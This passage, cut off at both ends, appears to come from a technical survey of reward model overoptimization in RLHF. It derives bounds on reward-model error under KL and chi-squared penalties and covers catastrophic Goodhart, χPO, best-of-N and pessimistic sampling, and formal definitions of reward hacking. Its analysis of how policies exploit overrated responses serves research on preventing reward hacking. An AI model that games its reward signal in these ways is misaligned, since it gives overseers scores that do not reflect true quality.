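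*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that if the largest and smallest errors differ by at most M, the average error can change by at most M · √(KL/2). This is because the average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2).

A second bound applies to sub-Gaussian errors, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The precise condition is that for every b > 0,

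E_ref[exp((Δ − E_ref[Δ])/b)] ≤ exp(σ²/(2b²)).

The Gibbs formula implies that E_π[Δ] − b · KL is at most b · log E_ref[exp(Δ/b)] for every policy π. The change in error is therefore at most b · KL + σ²/(2b). Setting b = σ/√(2 · KL) gives the bound σ · √(2 · KL). Errors with range M satisfy the condition with σ = M/2, which recovers the range bound.

If developers know only the variance σ² of the errors under the reference policy, the KL divergence gives no useful bound. They need the chi-squared divergence

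χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(u − 1)²], where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

which is twice the chi-squared penalty defined earlier, before multiplying by beta. The change in error is the average of (u − 1) · (Δ − E_ref[Δ]) over reference responses, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it by σ · √χ². Bakshi and Bose point out that no smaller bound holds for every error with this variance. The bound is exact when the reward model overrates each response in proportion to u − 1.

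The table applies the bounds to the Gibbs policy in the example of the rare bad response, where M = 2.

| | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.001 | 6.4 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.003 | 914 |
| True change in average error | 0.0034 | 1.91 |
| Range bound, M · √(KL/2) | 0.045 | 3.6 |
| Sub-Gaussian bound, σ · √(2 · KL) | 0.024 | 1.93 |
| Variance bound, σ · √χ² | 0.0034 | 1.91 |

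The change in error can never be larger than M, so the range bound is useless once the KL divergence passes 2 nats, because the bound then exceeds M. It would not have helped Ziegler and colleagues in their style tasks, where they held the divergence at 6 or 10 nats.

The sub-Gaussian bound looks tight at beta = 0.1, but it depends on a constant, σ, that is hard to measure. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.063, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.54, because one rare error is very large. Developers who used the standard deviation as σ would get a bound of 0.23, about an eighth of the true change.

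The variance bound is exact here because there are only two kinds of response. But it grows quickly with KL, because χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1. At 10 nats, √χ² is at least 148, so the standard deviation must be below 0.0007 to guarantee a change of at most 0.1.

A larger divergence does not imply more exploitation. Wahi gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference and have a true reward of zero, but the reward model wrongly scores the second one 1. A policy that gives the first response 70% of the time and the others 15% each is 0.28 nats from the reference, yet its average error falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that raises the second response to 40% by giving the third less often is only 0.013 nats from the reference, but its average error rises to 0.40.

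### Errors with heavy tails

The sub-Gaussian argument needs E_ref[exp(Δ/b)] to be finite for some b. For heavy-tailed errors it is infinite for every b, because the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, so a KL penalty offers no protection.

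To construct such a policy, take all responses that score above a threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. The average score rises by at least about c. If P(t) is these responses' probability under the reference, the KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log((c/t)/P(t)).

Suppose P(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The policy then gives a response from the tail once in 100,000 times. This raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With the exponential tail P(t) = exp(−t), the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold t.

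The construction also applies to language models because each token only extends the text and the score depends only on the finished response. Any reweighting of complete responses therefore corresponds to some token-by-token policy.

If the true reward has light tails, its average approaches its value under the reference policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. The score can therefore grow without limit while quality doesn't improve. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The penalized objective has no maximum in this case, and the Gibbs policy does not exist because its normalizing constant is infinite for every beta.

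The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow during training, which could also raise the true reward. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme and stay at the target by letting the quality of its other responses fall. They support this with an informal model but no proof.

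When errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true reward, the average true reward under the Gibbs policy grows without limit as beta approaches zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. This happens because exp((r + Δ)/beta) is the product of exp(r/beta) and exp(Δ/beta). With independent errors, the second factor doesn't affect how the policy reweights true reward, so the average true reward is the same as for a policy trained on r itself. The tails must be lighter than exponential, as a normal distribution's are, or the normalizing constant becomes infinite at small beta.

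Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also lead to different results when developers simply keep responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference level if the errors are heavy-tailed and grows without limit if they are sufficiently light-tailed. Both theorems also assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

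That assumption matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses. For true rewards between −1 and 1, it makes normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response whose true reward exceeds 6. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the errors favor the upper end of the mediocre range.)

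To see which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also close to normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

They then searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so there could still be a heavy tail further out. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, although heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too.

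Clipping the scores to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward is also bounded, the change in error then goes to zero as the KL divergence approaches zero. Clipping doesn't help with the rare bad response, because its error is only 2 and the policy moves 6.4 nats. Poor coverage causes that failure, and a different penalty can prevent it.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

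The variance bound suggests penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which limits how far errors can grow between the reference policy and the trained one. Let s(π) = √χ²(π ‖ π_ref), and suppose π̂ maximizes the reward model's score minus (beta/2) · s(π̂)². Applying the variance bound to π̂ and to a comparison policy π gives a gap in raw reward of at most

σ · s(π) + (beta/2) · s(π)² + σ · s(π̂) − (beta/2) · s(π̂)².

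The last two terms add up to at most σ²/(2 · beta), whatever π̂ is. The learned policy can therefore drop out of the bound, and choosing beta = σ/s(π) leaves

raw gap ≤ 2 · σ · s(π).

Only the comparison policy's coverage remains in the bound, as with pessimistic rewards, but developers don't need a confidence width for each response. A KL penalty doesn't allow this cancellation because s(π̂) can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. In the example of the rare bad response, with beta = 0.1 and a comparison policy that always gives good responses, the bound before tuning beta is 0.022. The true gap is 0.011, compared with 0.96 under the KL penalty.

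Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this idea into a version of DPO called χPO. DPO's loss contains beta · log u for the preferred and the rejected response. χPO replaces log u with

φ(u) = u + log u

and clips the resulting difference in implicit rewards to twice the reward range in either direction. The new function corresponds to a penalty of beta times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part is there for a technical reason. A chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and then the policy no longer determines their rewards. Any positive weight on the KL part, up to the weight of the chi-squared part, gives the same guarantee.

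With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under this penalty raises a response's probability by at most a factor of 1 + 1/beta. At beta = 0.1, this limit is 11 instead of 22,000, and the policy gives the rare bad response only 0.9% of the time.

Suppose the reward lies in a known class of N functions with values between 0 and R, where R is at least 1. With high probability and a suitable beta, χPO then has a gap in raw reward of at most order

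R · exp(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ)/n), where C = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

against any comparison policy π. For R = 1, C = 2, log(N/δ) = 10 and 33,000 comparisons, this is about 0.18, ignoring the constant. The best beta depends on unknown quantities. A beta chosen without them replaces √C with C in the bound. The theorem also uses density ratios, so it can't benefit when a reward model generalizes well to responses with familiar features.

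χPO handles the counterexample that defeats DPO with a supervised loss. In the case calculated earlier, with n = 33,000 and beta = 0.03, the χPO policy for the wrong reward function gives the worthless answer B about 0.03% of the time and otherwise almost always chooses the safe answer. In this example, DPO also lowers the probability of every answer in the data, preferred ones included, an effect that several groups have seen in practice.

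The experiments used a Pythia model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
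| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO tolerated weak penalties and long training far better than DPO did. But the same beta doesn't mean the same strength of optimization, since χPO adds a second penalty and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. At each method's best setting, the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is easier to tune safely, not that it makes a better model when developers tune DPO well.

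### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses from the reference policy, also stays close to that policy in KL divergence. The bound given earlier on this divergence is only 5.9 nats at N = 1,000.

Error can increase greatly even when the divergence is this modest. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average error of the selected responses by e · √N. The example of the rare bad response shows that the error can grow this fast. With N = 1,000, a batch contains at least one bad response 63% of the time, and best-of-N then selects a bad response. The average error is therefore 1.26, compared with a bound of 2.0.

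Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove matching results for the gap in raw reward. Once N is somewhat larger than C, the gap against a comparison policy with C = 1 + χ² is at most of order

R · C · log(R/e)/N + e · √N.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response, while the second term rises because the batch is also more likely to contain an overrated one. For any e up to 1/4 and any N above a constant, some problem has a gap of at least order e · √N, up to logarithmic factors.

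When C is moderate, best-of-N with the best choice of N guarantees a gap of order e^(2/3), and this guarantee can't be improved. If e is 0.01, e^(2/3) is about 0.046. Other methods can reach e · √C, the smallest gap that any method can guarantee. If the comparison policy's largest density ratio is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N nearly reaches this optimal rate.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for best-of-N that stays finite as N grows. The bound depends on the largest error for any response, not the root-mean-square error. It is compatible with the lower bound of Huang, Block and colleagues because that result uses a harder problem for each N, whereas for a fixed prompt the damage stops growing once best-of-N nearly always returns the top-scoring response. In the example of the rare bad response, the bound of Aminian and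 colleagues is about 65 for very large N, although the gap can't exceed 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues propose a replacement called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It works in three steps:

- Draw N responses from the reference policy and find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/beta) over them is 1.
- Draw responses again and accept each with probability max(0, r̂ − λ)/(R − λ).
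- Return the first accepted response, or one further draw if none is accepted.

The calculation that gave 2 · σ · s(π) applies here too, so with a suitable beta the gap is of order e · √C, which is optimal. The method needs on the order of R/beta draws, up to a logarithmic factor. More draws don't weaken the guarantee, because beta alone sets how strongly the method optimizes. In the running example, the share of bad responses therefore stays near the 1.1% found earlier for the chi-squared penalty, however large N becomes. Sampling the KL-regularized policy in the same way can take on the order of exp(R/beta) draws, or 22,000 for R = 1.

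The tests used math and science questions, four reward models and up to 8,192 sampled answers per question. When Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school math problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%.

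The pessimistic method had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations of three question sets and four reward models, but only one of these differences clearly exceeded the margin of error. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the authors chose its best beta but used a fixed N for best-of-N. They suggest that best-of-N suits tasks with right-or-wrong answers, because a policy that spreads evenly over the correct answers has no unusually large density ratios.

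Aminian and colleagues study a gentler variant that samples one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(r̂/beta). In their test with a weak reward model, this randomness reduced the harm from large N. But as N grows, the method approaches the ordinary Gibbs policy, so it then protects no better than a KL penalty.

### Why greedy sampling can still work

Huang, Zhan and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization. However, Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the resulting Gibbs policy, is efficient with only a KL penalty. Both theorems are correct, and they do not conflict because they measure different values and treat beta differently.

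Wu and colleagues fix beta and bound the gap in regularized value, using on the order of exp(2/beta)/epsilon comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues measure raw reward and let developers choose any beta for each n. In their counterexample, the KL-regularized policy fails if beta is at most 1/(2 log n), or equivalently if n is at most exp(1/(2 · beta)).

The counterexample therefore lies well outside the range in which greedy sampling has a guarantee. At beta = 0.03, such a counterexample exists for every n up to 17 million, while the theorem for greedy sampling requires more than 10³¹ comparisons. Measuring regularized value would not by itself remove the conflict, because in the example of the rare bad response at beta = 0.1, the regularized gap is even larger than the loss of true reward. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring enough comparisons to reveal the bad response.

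The two results also agree on the raw reward that greedy sampling can achieve. A guarantee for raw reward has the extra term beta · K, where K is the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference. To shrink this term, developers have to lower beta as they collect more data. But the factor exp(2/beta) outweighs the benefit of more data unless beta stays above a multiple of 1/log n. The best guarantee for raw reward is therefore of order K/log n. The second prompt in the counterexample of Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows that the logarithm is unavoidable.

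Halving a gap of order 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 33,000 to about a billion. With χPO, whose guarantee is of order 1/√n, halving the gap requires four times as many comparisons. Combining a KL penalty with a pessimistic reward also avoids the problem, because the reward estimate then guards against poorly covered responses, which the KL penalty is too weak to do alone.

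### Preferences without a true reward

χPO's main guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, the usual target is the minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can find this policy from data that cover only the policy itself. They construct two problems in which some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2. For any method and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of them. The duality gap measures how far an opponent can beat the learned policy, and it is zero for a minimax winner.

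Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. In one possible world, people prefer A to C two-thirds of the time and always prefer C to B. In another, they prefer B to C two-thirds of the time and always prefer C to A. Always giving A is best in the first world and always giving B is best in the second, and each of these policies has a density ratio of 2. Comparisons between the reference policy's answers never include C, so they look the same in both worlds. Whatever policy developers choose, in at least one world some answer beats it at least 58% of the time.

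If preferences come from a true reward, the data only need to show how good the comparison policy's responses are relative to the reference. Otherwise, the data must also cover the opponents that might beat the comparison policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that works if, for every policy, the data cover an opponent that is nearly the strongest against it.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee for general preferences is consistent with the impossibility result because their target also applies a KL penalty to the opponent. In the example, an opponent that gave C would have infinite KL divergence from the reference, so C no longer counts against either answer.

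## Policies that fully optimize the reward model and policies that do not

Most of the theorems so far describe a policy that balances the reward model's score against a KL penalty. Other theoretical work studies agents that optimize a flawed objective with few or no limits, and its conclusions are much more pessimistic. How much these conclusions apply to RLHF depends on how far the trained policy falls short of full optimization, and why.

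### Three policies

For a given reward model r̂, three policies matter:

- The full best response maximizes E_π[r̂] with no penalty. It gives only top-scoring responses, so it is unique unless several responses tie.
- The Gibbs policy π̂ maximizes E_π[r̂] − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref).
- The trained policy π̃ is the one that a training run ends with. It depends on the algorithm, the number of updates, the network and the random seed, and no formula gives it.

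As beta approaches zero, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the top-scoring responses, which is a full best response. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyzes overoptimization in this limit for simplicity. At any positive beta, the Gibbs policy can differ greatly from the full best response. The table shows how often each policy gives the rare bad response, for two values of that response's probability under the reference policy.

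| Policy | Reference probability 0.001 | Reference probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, beta = 1 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| Gibbs, beta = 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% |
| Gibbs, beta = 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% |
| Gibbs, beta = 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Full best response | 100% | 100% |

The policy that fully optimizes the reward model always gives the bad response, however rare it was under the reference policy. The Gibbs policy gives it more than half the time only when beta is below the thresholds found earlier (0.145 or 0.072).

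The claim that a policy "does not fully best-respond" to its reward model can mean two things. The Gibbs policy exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective, but it scores below the maximum reward because any further gain in reward would be smaller than the added penalty. A trained policy may not reach the maximum of even the penalized objective, because training was incomplete.

Full optimization can do better than KL regularization. If a reward model ranks the best response first but underestimates how much better it is, the fully optimized policy loses no true reward, while the Gibbs policy chooses that response too rarely. But the fully optimized policy is very sensitive to small score changes when responses are nearly tied. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their score difference moves from +0.001 to −0.001, the fully optimized policy switches from always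 choosing the first to always choosing the second. At beta = 0.1, the Gibbs policy's probability of choosing the first response only falls from 50.2% to 49.8%.

### Logit response and two meanings of exploitability

Game theorists have long studied players who favor better actions but do not always choose the best one. In a logit response, also called a quantal response, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/beta). McKelvey and Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on this rule, and it approaches the Nash equilibrium as players become perfectly rational, as *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) explains.

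The Gibbs policy is a logit response weighted by the reference policy. Without those weights, a logit player in the example at beta = 1 would choose the bad response (score 1) over the good one (score 0) 73% of the time, compared with 0.27% for the Gibbs policy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the logit rule to describe players with bounded rationality, whereas RLHF developers choose beta on purpose.

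In game theory, exploitability usually means how much players could gain by changing strategy. Bergerault and colleagues define a player's regret as the most that player could gain by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed, and the Nash gap as the larger of the two players' regrets. The exploitability of a reward model is instead the true reward that developers lose by optimizing a policy against that model at a stated strength.

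A policy with lower regret can also have lower true reward. In the example, the Gibbs policy at beta = 0.1 could raise its score by at most 0.043, so its regret is small, but its true reward is 0.956 below the reference policy's. The full best response has no regret, and its true reward is 0.999 below the reference policy's.

### What full optimization implies

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective omits at least one of them. The person wants more of each attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources. The key premise is complete optimization, meaning the agent's objective eventually reaches its highest attainable value or grows without limit.

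If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could still trade some of that attribute for one the reward includes. The main theorem is that the person's utility also ends below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

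Their example is a recommendation system with four equally valuable attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can total at most 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6.4. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, total utility can first rise from 18.8 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, but then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

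Limited optimization can therefore raise true utility even when complete optimization lowers it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the objective raise true utility if the objective contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and if the agent wastes no resources. The person then has to revise the objective as conditions change. The theorem about eventual loss assumes complete optimization, which a KL penalty prevents, so it doesn't cover the Gibbs policy at a fixed beta.

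In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, without assuming that the policy fully optimizes either. In one example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, no choice with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward.

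If the robot can randomize, however, raising its proxy reward can lower its true reward. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for an average of 1.5 rooms. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 but lowers its true reward from 1.5 to 1.

Their main theorem shows that this is typical. It covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all small changes to it. Unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy in the set, the pair is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically. In the single-response setting of RLHF, this means r̂ must equal the true reward up to a positive scale factor and a shift that can depend on the prompt. The policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference contain an open region, so limiting the divergence doesn't make an imperfect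 reward model unhackable.

However, the theorem concerns whether a harmful change exists, and optimization follows a particular path. The Gibbs policies for one reward model and different values of beta form a curve, which contains no open region if a prompt has at least three possible responses. The true reward changes along this curve at the rate

d E_π̂[r] / d(1/beta) = Cov_π̂(r, r̂).

Stronger optimization thus raises the true reward as long as scores and true rewards are positively correlated under the current policy.

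For example, suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% and a bad one 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and −1, but the reward model gives the bad answer a score of 1 and scores the other two correctly. This reward model is hackable, and a policy that fully optimizes it always gives the bad answer, for a true reward of −1. But the Gibbs policy's average true reward rises from 0.05 under the reference policy to 0.20 at beta = 0.2, then falls to −0.39 at beta = 0.1. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking.

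In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error in the reward model guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy earns almost as much true reward as the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are some data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They find that similar problems persist with regularization, including the kind used in RLHF.

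The rare bad response illustrates both results. The policy that fully optimizes the reward model gives a good answer whenever the reward model's average absolute error on reference responses is below 0.001, because ranking the bad response first requires an error at least that large. If the bad response were a thousand times rarer, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller to guarantee a good answer.

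With a KL penalty, a bad response makes up half the Gibbs policy's output if its score exceeds the others by about beta · log(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference policy. At beta = 0.1, this lead is 0.69 for p = 0.001 and 1.38 for p = 0.000001. The lead grows so slowly as p falls that its contribution to the average error goes to zero. So if scores have no upper limit, no nonzero test error, however small, is low enough to rule out this failure. If developers clip scores to between 0 and 1, a rare enough response becomes harmless at any fixed beta, but full optimization can still select it.

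### The policy that training produces

PPO is only one approximate way to optimize the penalized objective, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasizes, and a run can end well short of the Gibbs policy. With Ĵ again denoting the regularized value under the reward model, the optimization error is

ε_opt = Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π̃) = beta · KL(π̃ ‖ π̂).

Incomplete training adds this term to the loss. Xiong and colleagues set it to zero by assuming an exact oracle. The gap to the optimal policy is exactly ε_opt if the reward model is perfect. If the reward model is wrong, incomplete training can reduce the gap, because the trained policy may produce overrated responses less often than the Gibbs policy does. The table shows this for the rare bad response at beta = 0.1, assuming that training gradually raises its probability.

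| Probability of the bad response | Optimization error | Regularized gap to the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (reference policy) | 0.313 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.250 | 0.137 |
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.776 |
| 95.7% (Gibbs policy) | 0 | 1.60 |

Developers can't rely on this effect, because stopping early also forgoes real improvements.

The earlier bound on differences in true reward also applies to the trained policy and the Gibbs policy, with ε_opt in place of the regularized gap. For an optimization error of 0.001, the bound is 0.7 at beta = 0.001, ten times the bound at beta = 0.1. As the penalty weakens, nearly optimal policies can differ more from one another, so the theory constrains the trained policy less.

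*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that a policy that rarely differs from the Gibbs policy can still have an infinite KL penalty if it gives even one response that the reference policy never gives. Analyses of RLHF often avoid this case by assuming bounded probability ratios.

More training doesn't remove error caused by a limited policy class. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 0.2 higher than answer B for one prompt and 0.2 lower for another, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. At beta = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. A network that can't distinguish the prompts does best by giving both answers equally often, which leaves an optimization error of 0.043.

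### Sampled and clipped KL estimates

Training algorithms estimate the KL penalty from the log-ratios ℓ = log(π̃(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) of sampled responses. Individual log-ratios can be far from their average and can be negative. In the example, the Gibbs policy at beta = 0.1 has a log-ratio of 6.9 for a bad response and −3.1 for a good one, and its KL divergence is 6.4.

To reduce this noise, some developers clip ℓ to a range from −τ to τ. This changes the objective, because it caps the penalty on any response at beta · τ. PPO's own clipping is separate and limits the size of each update.

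Clipping can remove the protection that a low reference probability normally gives against a bad response. At beta = 0.15, the Gibbs policy gives the bad response 44% of the time if its reference probability is 0.001, and 0.08% of the time if it is 0.000001. With τ = 5, the penalty for the bad response is at most 0.75, less than the one-point gain in score. The policy that maximizes the clipped objective therefore gives the bad response 93% of the time in both cases. Training still has to sample the response before it can reinforce it, which may take a very long time in the rarer case.

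Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's measured and true regularized values. Developers measure the value with the reward model and the clipped penalty, on n prompts with K responses each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

- a sampling error, (1 + 2 · beta · τ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)))
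- a reward-shift error, √(1 + χ²) · e
- a clipping error, beta · E_π̃[max(0, |ℓ| − τ)].

Here e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from that distribution. The reward-shift term is close to the earlier variance bound, which holds for any policy, but it also accounts for a change in prompts. If a topic makes up 1% of the labelled prompts and 25% of the prompts in use, that change alone multiplies the bound by about 2.6.

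For the Gibbs policy in the example, with beta = 0.1, τ = 5, 1,000 prompts, one response per prompt and δ = 5%, the bound's three terms are 0.19, 1.91 and 0.18, which sum to 2.28. The measured value would average 0.49 and the true value is −1.60, so the actual difference is 2.09. More test prompts would reduce only the sampling error. The bound compares two values of the same policy, so it doesn't show how far the policy is from the optimum.

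A version of the theorem covers policies chosen with the same test data. Picking the best of 100 saved checkpoints raises the sampling error in this example from 0.19 to 0.28.

Tang and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing τ. If the sampling error is written as α · (1 + 2 · beta · τ), the bound is tightest when τ clips a fraction 2α of the log-ratios, which is 19% with 1,000 prompts and 1.9% with 100,000. The rule balances noise against bias in measuring a given policy. It doesn't account for how clipping changes the policy that training finds, so a threshold that suits evaluation could still make the penalty too weak during training.

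### Reward designers who anticipate the policy

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward designer as the leader and the KL-regularized language model as the follower. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) instead treats the policy as the leader and the retrained reward model as the follower.

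Wang and colleagues show that a designer who wants the highest raw utility should not always use the user's true reward. In their example, the reference policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With these values as rewards and beta = 1, the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. If the designer instead uses rewards of 0 and 3, the model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average utility rises to 1.69.

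They also find the best reward function with values between 0 and B. It gives B to every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The reason is that raising a response's score changes the policy's average utility at the rate

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − E_π[r]) / beta.

Raising a response's score therefore increases the policy's average utility if the response is better than that average and decreases it if the response is worse. So each response above the threshold should get the maximum score, and each response below it the minimum, where the threshold is the average utility of the policy that results from these scores.

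The advantage of exaggerated rewards disappears if the KL penalty reflects something the designer values, such as keeping the model's other skills. In the example, the regularized value is 1.16 with the true rewards and 0.69 with the exaggerated ones. No other reward can do better than the true one by this standard, because the true reward's Gibbs policy maximizes J.

Exaggeration also amplifies errors. The theorem treats the designer's reward model as the user's true utility, but in the example of the rare bad response, the reward model is wrong. At beta = 1, the policy under the threshold rule gives the bad response 0.27% of the time with B = 1, 2% with B = 3 and 96% with B = 10. Wang and colleagues therefore limit B, which keeps the KL divergence from the reference at most of order B/beta.

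A smoothed version of the threshold rule was used to steer the token choices of two 8-billion-parameter models without retraining them. It achieved the highest average reward in every setting, as scored by the same reward model that guided the steering. GPT-4 judged its responses at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in about 67% of comparisons.

If a reward ranks the neutral answer first by only 0.1 and beta = 1, the regularized model would give that answer just 11% of the time. A designer who assumes full optimization would expect a utility of 2 from any reward that ranks the neutral answer first, and so would see no reason to exaggerate its lead. The same assumption would lead a designer worried about overrated responses to treat every response that scores above the best one as equally urgent to correct, even though a regularized policy rarely gives such a response if its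 lead in score is well below beta · log(1/p).

*Beyond Best Response* (2026) proves a related result for a defender facing an attacker who uses a logit response. As the attacker approaches full optimization, the defender's best achievable value approaches its value against a full best response, under a condition on ties. However, the defender's best strategy need not approach the one designed for a full best response. A model of the attacker can therefore give an accurate estimate of the defender's best value but still lead to the wrong strategy.

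Regularization also makes the leader's problem easier to analyze. *Responding to Promises* (2024) shows that the leader's payoff changes smoothly with the leader's strategy when the follower uses a logit response. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) proves that a regularized follower has a unique optimal policy. It also shows that if training is incomplete and the follower's optimization error is at most ε, the leader's best value changes by at most a constant times √(ε/beta), the same dependence as in the earlier bound on true reward.

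In other models, both players are policies. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the follower answers after seeing the leader's response, and the leader tries to write a response that people will prefer to the follower's. The solution is unique when both players have a KL penalty. Without penalties, a deterministic solution exists but may not be unique.

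Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a similar game to find errors in preference models. The leader writes a response, and the follower looks for an alternative that makes an ensemble disagree about which is better. The leader tries to write responses that make this difficult. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, the trained policies produced more comparisons that the ensemble disagreed about and got wrong. Such comparisons are good candidates for human labels.

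Their theorem gives both policies exactly, for any payoff u. The follower uses the Gibbs policy for u, and the leader avoids responses that give the follower a high regularized value,

b · log E_ref[exp(u/b)],

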